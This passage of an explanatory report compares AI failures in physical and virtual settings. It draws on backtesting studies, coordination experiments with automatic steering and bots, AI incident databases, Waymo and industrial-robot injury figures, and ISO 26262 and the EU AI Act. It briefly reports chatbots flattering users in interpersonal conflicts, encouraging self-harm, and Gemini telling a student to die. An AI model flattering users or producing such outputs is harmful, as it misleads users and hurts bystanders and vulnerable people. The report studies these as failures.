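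The selling program from the Flash Crash would also have looked harmless in a replay of a calm day. In the real market, its own sales added to the trading volume, which made it sell faster. A replay could not have shown this because the recorded volume stays the same whatever the program sells.

A second weakness of backtests is that the strategies chosen for doing best may only have been lucky. If 1,000 worthless strategies each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 strategies from Quantopian, an online platform, with at least six months of later results. The backtest's Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a strategy's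 developer had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest.

The study covers trading algorithms in general, not AI in particular, and many Quantopian users were amateurs, so a careful firm might do better. But the backtests predicted later results poorly even though those results also came from recorded prices, which don't show how other traders would have reacted.

Agents that use websites run into the same limit sooner. Suppose a tester saves every page that a person visited while booking a nine o'clock flight. If the agent chooses the ten o'clock flight, it needs a page that nobody saved. The tester can mark the choice as wrong, though it may be a good one, or build a working imitation of the site by guessing how the real one would respond. On the live site, the price may rise while the agent is still choosing, or the site may block the agent as a suspected bot.

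Replay fails in the same way when engineers test new driving software on a recorded drive. The other drivers keep to their recorded paths even if the simulated car brakes earlier. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash varied how Elaine Herzberg walked, but her movements were scripted, so the simulations couldn't show how she would have reacted to a car that slowed down.

### Changes that defeat tests in both settings

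Tests are weakest when other people respond to what the system does, whether on the road or on a network. Engineers can include simulated people or agents in a test, but they then have to check whether these behave like the real ones. A limited trial with real users is better evidence, provided a failure in the trial can't do serious harm.

In both settings, a system can also encounter a rare combination of conditions or rules that nobody thought to try, and an update to the system itself can introduce a fault where older tests found none. Engineers should rerun old tests after each update, but in both the Knight Power Peg and Waymo school bus cases, an old feature became dangerous when something else in the software changed.

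Wear, weather and inaccurate physics simulations mainly affect physical machines. But other people can change a program's environment overnight. A website may move its payment button, or a supplier may change its data format, for every user at once. A city can't rebuild all its junctions that quickly. However, software developers can often save the new version of a page or data file and rerun their tests on it the same day, whereas Waymo had to wait for rain or flood a road of its own.

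## Whether a machine's presence changes how people treat one another

People may treat one another differently when a machine is present, whereas a physical hazard such as a flood stays the same. A driver may stop letting other drivers through, or an office worker may stop asking colleagues for help. People are often the last safeguard when a machine fails, so if they stop watching out for one another, a failure is more likely to go uncorrected.

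A machine can change relations between people who never discuss it, in at least four ways:

- It can take over a courtesy. If cars avoid every collision automatically, neither driver needs to give way.
- It can change what people infer about each other. A warm message means less to somebody who suspects that software wrote it.
- It can set an example. People may talk more openly about their own mistakes after a robot in their team apologizes for one.
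- It can replace a conversation. A new employee who asks a chatbot for help doesn't ask the colleague at the next desk, who never learns that the newcomer is struggling.

### Presence, operation and failure

A machine may affect how people treat one another by being present, by working properly or by failing, and these effects are easy to confuse. For example, a researcher who counts how often colleagues in an office ask each other for help might attribute a change to the machine's presence when its failures caused it.

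| Condition | Requests per week | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 20 | |
| Assistant installed but switched off | 18 | −2 (presence) |
| Assistant working properly | 11 | −7 (correct operation) |
| Assistant often giving wrong answers | 15 | +4 (failure) |

Most of the loss of five requests a week came from the assistant working well, and its wrong answers sent people back to their colleagues. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would make the wrong answers look responsible for the loss. To measure the effect of failure, researchers have to compare a failing machine with the same machine working properly, and most experiments in this field don't make this comparison.

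### Drivers who stopped taking turns

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) paired 300 people recruited online. Each person drove a palm-sized robot car by remote control along a single-lane road towards their partner's car. They earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly and nothing if they crashed. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and 15 pairs played each version of the game.

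Game theorists call this "chicken". Suppose a clear run is worth $1 and swerving costs 40 cents. Two drivers who always swerve earn 60 cents each per round, while two who take turns swerving average 80 cents each. If neither swerves, both earn nothing.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once when they came close to an obstacle. Others had automatic steering, which swerved them off the road at the last moment. Both systems followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages ("Go ahead." and "Thank you!"). The table shows the share of rounds in which partners took turns giving way.

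| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking also made people more willing to give way without getting anything in return. Among pairs without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with no assistance, 48.6% with automatic braking and 4.7% with automatic steering. Automatic braking gave drivers more time to see what their partner was doing, but with automatic steering they had little reason to care what their partner did.

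The loss of turn-taking is hard to call a harm within the game. If an automatic swerve costs only 10 cents, two drivers who head straight for each other earn 90 cents each, more than they would get by taking turns. In the experiment, people with automatic steering crashed less than those with no assistance and earned more than any other group, but they weren't more satisfied with their partners. Across the experiment, people liked partners who gave way to them, however much they themselves earned.

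The version with both systems tested whether financial incentives alone explained the results. Its automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so taking turns paid best again. Yet pairs who could send messages took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% without assistance. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people had stopped seeing the road as a shared problem. That is plausible, but a single pair that takes turns in all ten rounds adds 6.7 percentage points to its group's figure, so a few very cooperative pairs could account for much of the gap.

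In a supplementary experiment, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after five rounds and told the players. People quickly stopped giving way when it was switched on, but they did not give way significantly more often in the five rounds after it was switched off. With only 15 pairs, this result can't rule out a modest recovery, and a longer game might have shown a larger one.

The steering in these experiments was switched off with a warning and never failed, but a follow-up gives some idea of what would happen if it did. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people play the same game with physical or virtual cars. Drivers without automatic steering swerved before reaching the distance at which it would have acted in 61.3% of cases, compared with 23.5% for drivers who had it.

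At that distance, the centres of the two cars were about 210 millimetres apart. The physical cars in the 2023 experiment were about 65 millimetres long and had a top speed of about 300 millimetres a second, so two of them at full speed would have collided about 0.24 seconds later. The video took about 0.3 seconds to reach the players, so nobody could have reacted in time if the steering had silently failed, and about twice as many drivers would still have been heading straight on. Besides being courteous, giving way early had reduced the risk of a collision if the steering failed.

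In the 2025 experiment, none of the 60 pairs with automatic steering took turns, whether their cars were physical or virtual. This result makes the original finding more credible, but three of the four authors had also run the first experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

### Bots that made mistakes on purpose

Machine errors can help people work together. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave a puzzle to 4,000 people in 230 groups. Each group was a network with 20 positions. Players chose one of three colours and tried to differ from everyone they were linked to, but they could see only those neighbours. Each group had five minutes, and players earned more if their group finished sooner.

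Groups often got stuck because no player could reduce the number of clashes by changing their own colour. Somebody had to briefly increase the number of clashes before the group could find a solution. In most groups, three of the players were simple bots, and the others didn't know this. The bots usually chose the colour that clashed least with their neighbours, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time.

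Groups with bots that chose at random 10% of the time and sat in the best-connected positions solved the puzzle in 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups made up only of people. Their median time was 103 seconds, compared with 232. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. Even if the bots had no real effect, there would be up to about a 37% chance that at least one of the nine comparisons would look significant by luck. However, an overall test also found differences between the conditions, and a further 340 people who knew about the bots finished in similar times.

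*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) provides further support, but because it studies artificial agents, it can only show that the mathematics works, not that people respond to random choices in the same way.

The bots also changed how people played with one another. Bots with 10% randomness reduced deadlocks even between people who had no direct link to a bot. With 30% randomness, people at the edges of the network became more erratic too, and groups got stuck about as much as they did without bots. People were also less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were more random.

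The researchers intended these random choices, but a player could not tell them from faults, so the experiment is useful evidence on how machine errors spread through a group. It suggests that a low error rate can help people break a bad habit, while a higher one makes them less reliable towards each other. The benefit of a low error rate probably applies only where mistakes do little harm. A wrong colour delays the group by a few seconds, but a hospital could hardly accept a program that picked one dose in ten at random.

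A machine that works correctly can also make people more cooperative. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game in which each player could pay to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines over time in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. These bots changed which people dealt with each other, unlike automatic steering, which made other people matter less to each driver.

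### A robot that admits its mistakes

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 153 people in 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot as a fourth player. Everyone laid railway track on their own tablet, and if one player failed, the whole group failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that each player, including the robot, failed twice in 30 rounds.

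After each round, the robot made a personal remark, gave a fact about the game or kept silent, depending on the group. The personal remarks included apologies for its mistakes, stories about its soccer team and deliberately bad jokes. People who heard these remarks talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 seconds in groups that heard facts and 120 in groups with a silent robot. They talked mostly to each other rather than to the robot. People who heard the personal remarks also described their groups as more fun and more positive, but not more supportive.

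The robot failed equally often in every group, so its failures can't explain the difference between them. The groups differed in how the robot spoke, after successes as well as failures. Its apologies were mixed with jokes and stories, and any of these could have got people talking. An experiment on the effect of failure would need to compare robots that failed with robots that didn't, all making the same kinds of remark.

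The experiment can't isolate the effect of the robot's presence either, since every group had a robot. It does show that people shared the talking more evenly when the robot spoke, whichever kind of remark it made. Traeger and colleagues treat more conversation as an improvement. That seems right for strangers playing a game, but more conversation might be a distraction during an emergency in a control room.

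### Suggested replies and flattering advice

Many messaging services offer "smart replies", short answers suggested by software that a user can send with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomized experiments on their effects. People who used the suggestions wrote more positively, and partners thought better of each other. But people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using smart replies, as Dolan (2023) reports in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*.

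People judged a partner harshly when they believed the partner had used the tool, whether or not the partner had. The tool's presence on a service could therefore damage trust even between two people who write every word themselves, because each knows the other might have used it. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on the tool's use, because people formed their own suspicions, and someone who already finds a partner cold may be quicker to suspect a machine.

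Telling people that a machine is involved affects them more in some tasks than in others. Players who knew about the bots in the colour puzzle did about as well as those who didn't. But *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* cites a study in which people cooperated less in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that rewards betrayal, when told that their opponent was a program. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that people felt less close to a conversation partner labelled as an AI and wrote shorter replies. Knowing about the bots may have mattered less in the colour puzzle because it paid everyone for the same result, so nobody had to rely on a neighbour's goodwill.

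A language model's advice can affect people who never use the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by a team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford University, reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

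This experiment is more directly relevant to failure than the games are, because everyone in it used a chatbot and what varied was a defect in the answers, flattery. Flattery is a failure if the user wanted honest advice, even if the developer was aiming for high ratings. It is also hard to correct, since the user likes the answer and the other person in the quarrel, a bystander who can't avoid the harm, never sees it.

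### From games to roads, offices and homes

Laboratory games can show what caused a change in behaviour, because researchers assign people to each version at random, but they are much less reliable for predicting behaviour elsewhere. The 2025 driving experiment shows how much a small change of setting can matter. All the players watched a screen at home, but some knew their car was physical and others knew it was virtual. Without automatic steering, pairs who could send messages took turns in 24.7% of rounds with physical cars and 17.3% with virtual ones, while pairs who could not send messages took turns in 4.7% of rounds with physical cars and 15.3% with virtual ones.

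With 15 pairs per version, one or two cooperative pairs could produce either gap. If the pattern is real, an effect found in a virtual setting might even run in the opposite direction in a physical one. Shirado and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing from such experiments.

Real roads differ from the game in ways that probably make the effect smaller:

- Drivers usually meet a stranger once, not the same partner ten times, so they have little chance to return a favour.
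- They seldom know what equipment the other car has, whereas the players always did.
- Emergency steering rarely acts on the road, but players left the swerve to it 71% of the time with messages and 88% without.
- A crash can kill them, not just cost them $1.50.

The result might apply better to a narrow village lane where the same neighbours meet every morning. Researchers could test this by filming such lanes before and after many residents buy cars with the feature, and comparing them with similar lanes where few do. They would also need to count collisions, since residents might reasonably care more about reducing crashes than about whether drivers wave to each other.

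The railway game lasted a single session, and nearly three-quarters of the players hardly knew their teammates. In workplaces, people know each other, have different amounts of power and work together for years. Evidence from real teams would be more useful, but the best-known example offers little. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), a workshop record, the psychologist Tara Behrend describes a study in which teams collaborated less well after they adopted Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

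The record omits the study's name, size and method, and how much worse the teams became. Without these details, we can't tell whether the decline was caused by Alexa's presence, its useful answers or its mistakes, or would have happened anyway. The account is therefore weak evidence about how a machine's presence affects people, though it does give researchers good reason to study the question.

Other speakers at the workshop suggested how such a decline might happen. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University said that people who routinely use AI may deal less with each other and rely too much on its output, so that colleagues no longer pass on expertise. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls, leaving staff with one difficult call after another. They became more stressed and anxious. The system was doing what the company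 wanted, but tired employees may well be less patient with callers.

Games between strangers are an even poorer guide to families, whose members have long histories and can't easily choose new partners. A couple who use a shared calendar to avoid arguing about who collects the children may be happier for it, or they may lose one of the few conversations they have each day. Cheng's experiment comes closer to family life because people brought real conflicts to it, but it measured how willing they felt to make peace, not whether they later apologized or the other person accepted.

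## What incident records show about who is hurt and how badly

If AI failures do worse harm in physical settings than in virtual ones, the difference should appear in records of real incidents. Researchers now have thousands of these records, but most are based on news stories, and few include how often people used the same system safely.

### How an event gets into a database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Experts and members of the public submit reports, which editors review and group by incident. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. The database includes alleged harms and near misses, so an entry doesn't prove that AI hurt anyone.

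The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers the same incidents. It uses a language model to read the reports and classify each incident by cause, kind of risk and severity of harm, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The model rates ten types of harm, including injury, financial loss and loss of privacy, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but considers the results only indicative.

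According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI led to harm (incidents) or plausibly could have (hazards). Another model uses the three top-ranked articles on each event to record the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The OECD does not independently check whether the articles are accurate.

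In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository of AI and algorithm controversies. They removed duplicates, as well as OECD entries in which no harm had occurred.

| Collection | Latest count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents | 18 November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | About 17,930 incidents and hazards | 27 September 2026 |
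| Allmendinger and colleagues' merged set | 9,001 incidents | Early September 2026 |

The OECD list is about 11 times as long as the AIID's, but only 6,129 of the incidents in the merged set came from the OECD alone. Much of the difference in length therefore comes from different counting methods.

### Counts by type and severity

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker on 10 June 2026.

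| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

In the largest group of incidents, people used AI to do harm, for example by cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. Most of these cases aren't failures, because the AI did what its user wanted. The second group is more relevant to this report, but it puts cars and chatbots together. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, told TIME that lumping such different technologies together makes it very difficult to see trends.

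For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated negligible and only 10 catastrophic. Giudici and colleagues give each type of harm a score that rises as more incidents get high ratings. Financial harm scores 0.31 and physical harm 0.27, which correspond to average ratings of about 1.3 and 1.1. The scores mainly reflect how common each type of harm is in the database, because the averages include every incident, and hundreds of scams and fake videos injured nobody. The higher score for financial harm therefore doesn't mean that losing money is worse than being injured.

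Another ranking in the same paper measures how unevenly the incidents fall across the severity levels. Environmental, infrastructure, property and physical harm are at the top, but this doesn't support the physical view, because Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't mean greater severity. Environmental harm comes first because nearly every incident is rated negligible for it.

The tracker also classifies incidents by type of harm, not by setting. Physical harm can come from a virtual setting, as when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and a failure in a physical setting may only damage property, as when a robotaxi dents a gate. To test the physical view, someone would have to review the incidents again and record whether the AI system's output directly moved anything.

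### Three measures of harm

"Worse harm" can mean more harm per failure, more harm per hour or mile of use, or more harm in total. The three are related:

harm per hour = failures per hour × average harm per failure

total harm = harm per hour × hours of use

The figures in this table are illustrative, and the points are the same as in the earlier example of the photo app and the car.

| | Delivery robots | Chatbot |
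|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 1 million | 100 million |
| Failures per 10,000 hours | 1 | 100 |
| Average harm per failure | 500 points | 2 points |
| Harm per 10,000 hours | 500 points | 200 points |
| Total harm | 50,000 points | 2 million points |

The robots do 250 times as much harm per failure as the chatbot and 2.5 times as much per hour, but the chatbot does 40 times as much in total because people use it much more. If engineers cut the robots' failures to a fifth, the robots would do 100 points of harm per 10,000 hours and the chatbot would be worse per hour as well, though each robot failure would still do 250 times as much harm as a chatbot failure.

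The physical view's arguments about speed and energy concern harm per failure. A person deciding whether to ride in a driverless car needs to know the harm per mile, and a health ministry deciding where to spend its budget may care most about total harm.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The count doesn't measure any of these separately, so if it doubles in a year, any of the three may have doubled.

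### Driverless cars

Crashes involving driverless cars are better documented than the failures of most other AI systems because companies have to report crashes and some also publish their mileage. Since June 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the agency. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes in which an automated system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Espeland (2026), also at NHTSA, says these crashes happened between July 2021 and June 2025 and makes no safety claims from them. That is sensible because the count includes no mileage and doesn't show who was at fault.

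Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas by June 2026, according to the company's figures. It calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58, or one per 90 million miles instead of one per 4.7 million.

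The exact percentage is uncertain because it is based on only 3 crashes. If only chance affects the count, 3 crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. The reduction could therefore be as small as 85% or as large as 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless Waymo miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports a 94% reduction in serious or fatal crashes over more than 220 million miles, but notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are still too rare to compare reliably, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over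 220 million miles.

These figures show that a physical setting can have a low rate of harm per mile even though a single failure can cripple somebody. They don't measure harm per failure, because a car can crash without having failed, and failures that injure nobody aren't in the injury count. The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, for example, hit nobody. A robotaxi can also have few injuries per mile partly because its sensors and brakes correct most errors in time, which is consistent with the physical view.

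### Industrial robots

Official figures on industrial robots cover deaths and serious injuries, but not the hours people spend near the machines. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. He found 41 deaths involving robots, or about 1.6 a year, out of roughly 5,000 workplace deaths a year from all causes. In 78% of the robot deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

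US employers must report amputations and injuries that put a worker in hospital. Sanders and colleagues (2024) searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries. Fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet. Some states run their own workplace safety programmes, so the national total was probably higher.

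Neither study separates robots that used AI from those that didn't. Most industrial robots of the time repeated movements that an engineer had programmed, though some of the newer mobile ones probably used machine learning to recognize obstacles. The figures are therefore good evidence of the injuries a moving machine can cause, but poor evidence of how often AI causes them. They also can't be used to estimate how often a robot's mistake did no harm, because the reporting rule covers only serious injuries.

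### Who gets hurt

Most of the workers who died were near a machine that their job required them to approach. Fences kept other people away. Driverless cars put more bystanders at risk, such as the pedestrians in the Cruise and Tempe crashes, as well as passengers and people in other vehicles.

Virtual systems can hurt people other than their users. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, which threatened their income. The student had chosen to use the chatbot and could close it, but the news outlets had no practical way to avoid Google's search engine.

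Victims are harder to count in virtual cases, because a stranger who loses a job or a loan through software may never learn that it was involved. A person near a robot can see it and may be able to move out of its way.

The records contain some evidence of unequal exposure, but little of it gives a rate. About 85% of the people killed in Layne's robot cases were men, probably because of who did the jobs near the machines. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents that harmed children or put them at risk. This shows that children are often affected, but not that they are at greater risk than adults, because nobody counted how often either group encountered the systems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that harms vary with age, race, gender and political identity.

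Better comparisons would need more detail about the victims. *AI Harmonics* (2025) finds that many incident databases don't record enough about who was affected. Even a record that identifies the victim as a "customer" can describe someone who lost a few dollars or someone who lost their savings.

### What the records leave out

Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events covered in English and too few slow or widespread harms. This makes serious physical accidents easier to find than many virtual harms. For example, a crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, none of which exist when a chatbot makes somebody a little lonelier each week.

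News coverage also makes the average recorded accident more severe than the average accident. Suppose warehouse robots bump into people 1,000 times and cause 10 serious injuries. If newspapers report all 10 serious injuries and 10 of the other 990 bumps, half of the recorded incidents will be serious, although the true share is 1%. Virtual incidents are subject to a similar bias, but it may be stronger or weaker, so comparing averages from the database won't remove the bias.

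Changes in news coverage can also distort trends. According to an OECD (2026) presentation, the monitor's incident count is rising, but incidents remain a stable share of all AI news events. The count could therefore be rising only because journalists write more about AI.

In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while incidents involving generated images, video or voices grew to about half of the total. The first share could have fallen even if systems became no more reliable. For example, if capability and robustness failures stayed at 60 a year while deepfake incidents rose from 40 to 180, the failures' share would fall from 60% to 25%.

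Companies keep many losses private. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, point out that admitting a problem can expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. A trading firm whose program loses $2 million may tell nobody outside the firm, though Knight Capital's loss was far too large to hide.

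Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable news. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to people who have no dealings with a company may never cost it money.

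Social media can reveal some harms that news reports miss. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. Some users grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion, and others complained that employers had introduced AI too early. But the posts include worries as well as actual harm, and about 30% of the selected posts that were checked didn't belong. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public, so the posts can't show how common a harm is.

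A single event can appear more than once. The OECD adds new articles to an event for only four days, and it warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A crash, the lawsuit over it and the verdict could each add to the total.

One entry can also cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents for 2024, each involving one person. The 12 incidents for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries covered large groups of users. Recorded incidents therefore rose sixfold, while recorded cases rose at least 5,000-fold, though much of the rise in cases may come from a change in what people reported.

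Investigators may also disagree about whether AI caused the harm. One of the AIID's earliest entries concerns two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down after receiving false readings from a sensor. The software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so a narrow definition of AI would exclude these deaths from the database. Including or excluding this entry would greatly change any total of deaths in physical settings.

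Disputes over chatbot incidents are more often about whether the chatbot caused the harm than about definitions, and the parties may settle before a court decides, as they did in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that some uncertainty over cause and severity is unavoidable.

### Data that would settle the question

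The records support some comparisons within one setting, such as Waymo's cars against human drivers in the same cities. Trends within one database can also be informative if reporting habits stay the same. But the records don't establish that physical settings produce worse harm than virtual ones. Given the robot injuries, physical failures plausibly do more harm on average, while virtual failures plausibly do more in total because so many people use chatbots. Neither average nor total harm has been measured well enough to compare the two settings.

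To measure harm per failure, researchers would need to count failures whether or not anybody complained. Robot companies could log every unexpected movement and the hours that people spent within a robot's reach. Chatbot companies could let independent reviewers check a random sample of conversations and follow up with users who agreed to take part. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, reviewers would need to check about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They would do better to sample high-risk topics more heavily and adjust the results for that.

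Both groups would have to rate severity on the same scale. Health researchers already use years of healthy life lost to compare injuries with depression and early death. Financial losses don't fit that scale easily, so researchers should report them separately, along with the share of savings each victim lost.

The best comparison would follow one model through two products, such as the chatbot and cooking robot in the earlier stove example. Researchers could look for the same mistake in both and record how often someone corrected it and what happened when nobody did. Since the model and the mistake would be the same, they could much more confidently attribute a difference in harm to the setting.

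## How laws and standards take account of the setting

Lawmakers and engineers have to decide now which systems need strict rules, before anyone has measured the harm per failure in every setting. They base different rules on different features of the setting.

| Rule | What it sorts by | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars | Possible injury, and whether a driver can prevent it | Physical action |
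| EU AI Act | The product an AI system belongs to, or the job it does | Physical action for products, people for jobs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The kind of damage and who suffers it | Physical action, extended to some virtual harm |
| OECD classification framework | The context, including who can refuse the output | People |
| US market access rule | Direct connection to an exchange | Virtual action and structure |

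The match is loose, because the people who wrote these rules were not trying to settle which view is right.

### Functional safety and ISO 26262

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker's engineers list hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights going out on a winding country road at night. The engineers then rate each event on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* and Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* describe:

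- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and depends on how much of the car's operating life it spends where the hazard can occur.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and refers to what the driver can do, not the car's electronics.

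A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, where D is the strictest. If any rating is 0, the event gets no level. Otherwise, adding the three ratings gives the same result as the table, where a total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. For a total of 6 or less, the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough.

Adding works because the steps on two of the scales are roughly factors of ten. E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1 to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%. Adding such scores is like multiplying the chances behind them, so the method amounts to using the four-factor model in reverse:

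acceptable chance of failure = acceptable harm / (exposure × chance of no correction × severity)

For level D, the target is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation. Software doesn't break at random, so for software a higher level means stricter methods of design, review and testing.

Suppose a car's brakes stop responding to the pedal. The ratings below are illustrative.

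| | Car park, 10 km/h | Motorway, 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injury | S3: possible deaths |
| Exposure | E3: 5% of driving time | E4: 30% of driving time |
| Controllability | C2: most drivers stop with the parking brake | C3: many drivers hit the queue ahead |
| Sum | 6 | 10 |
| Level | None | D |

The same brake fault is more dangerous on the motorway than in the car park, because the car has 121 times as much kinetic energy and the driver has a much harder job. The car uses the same brakes in both places. Jama Software explains that a safety goal covering several events takes the highest safety integrity level among them, so this car needs level D everywhere. A shuttle whose operational design domain is limited to car parks could have a lower level.

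The ratings also depend on who the engineers assume is in the car park. If the shuttle has no driver, nobody can pull the parking brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the sum rises to 7, or level A. If, in addition, the person behind it is a crouching toddler, severity becomes S3 and the level rises to C, even though the speed and brakes are the same. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives example results that should make such judgements more consistent, but it covers only collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

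Severity in ISO 26262 means bodily injury. If a fault made a car pay thousands of false road tolls from its owner's account, the severity would be S0, so the fault would get no safety integrity level. The standard also covers only malfunctions, and Exponent found no malfunction that caused the Cruise crash. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as designed but whose design can't handle the situation.

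### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to check the product before sale. Many medical devices meet both conditions. Cars are largely an exception, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

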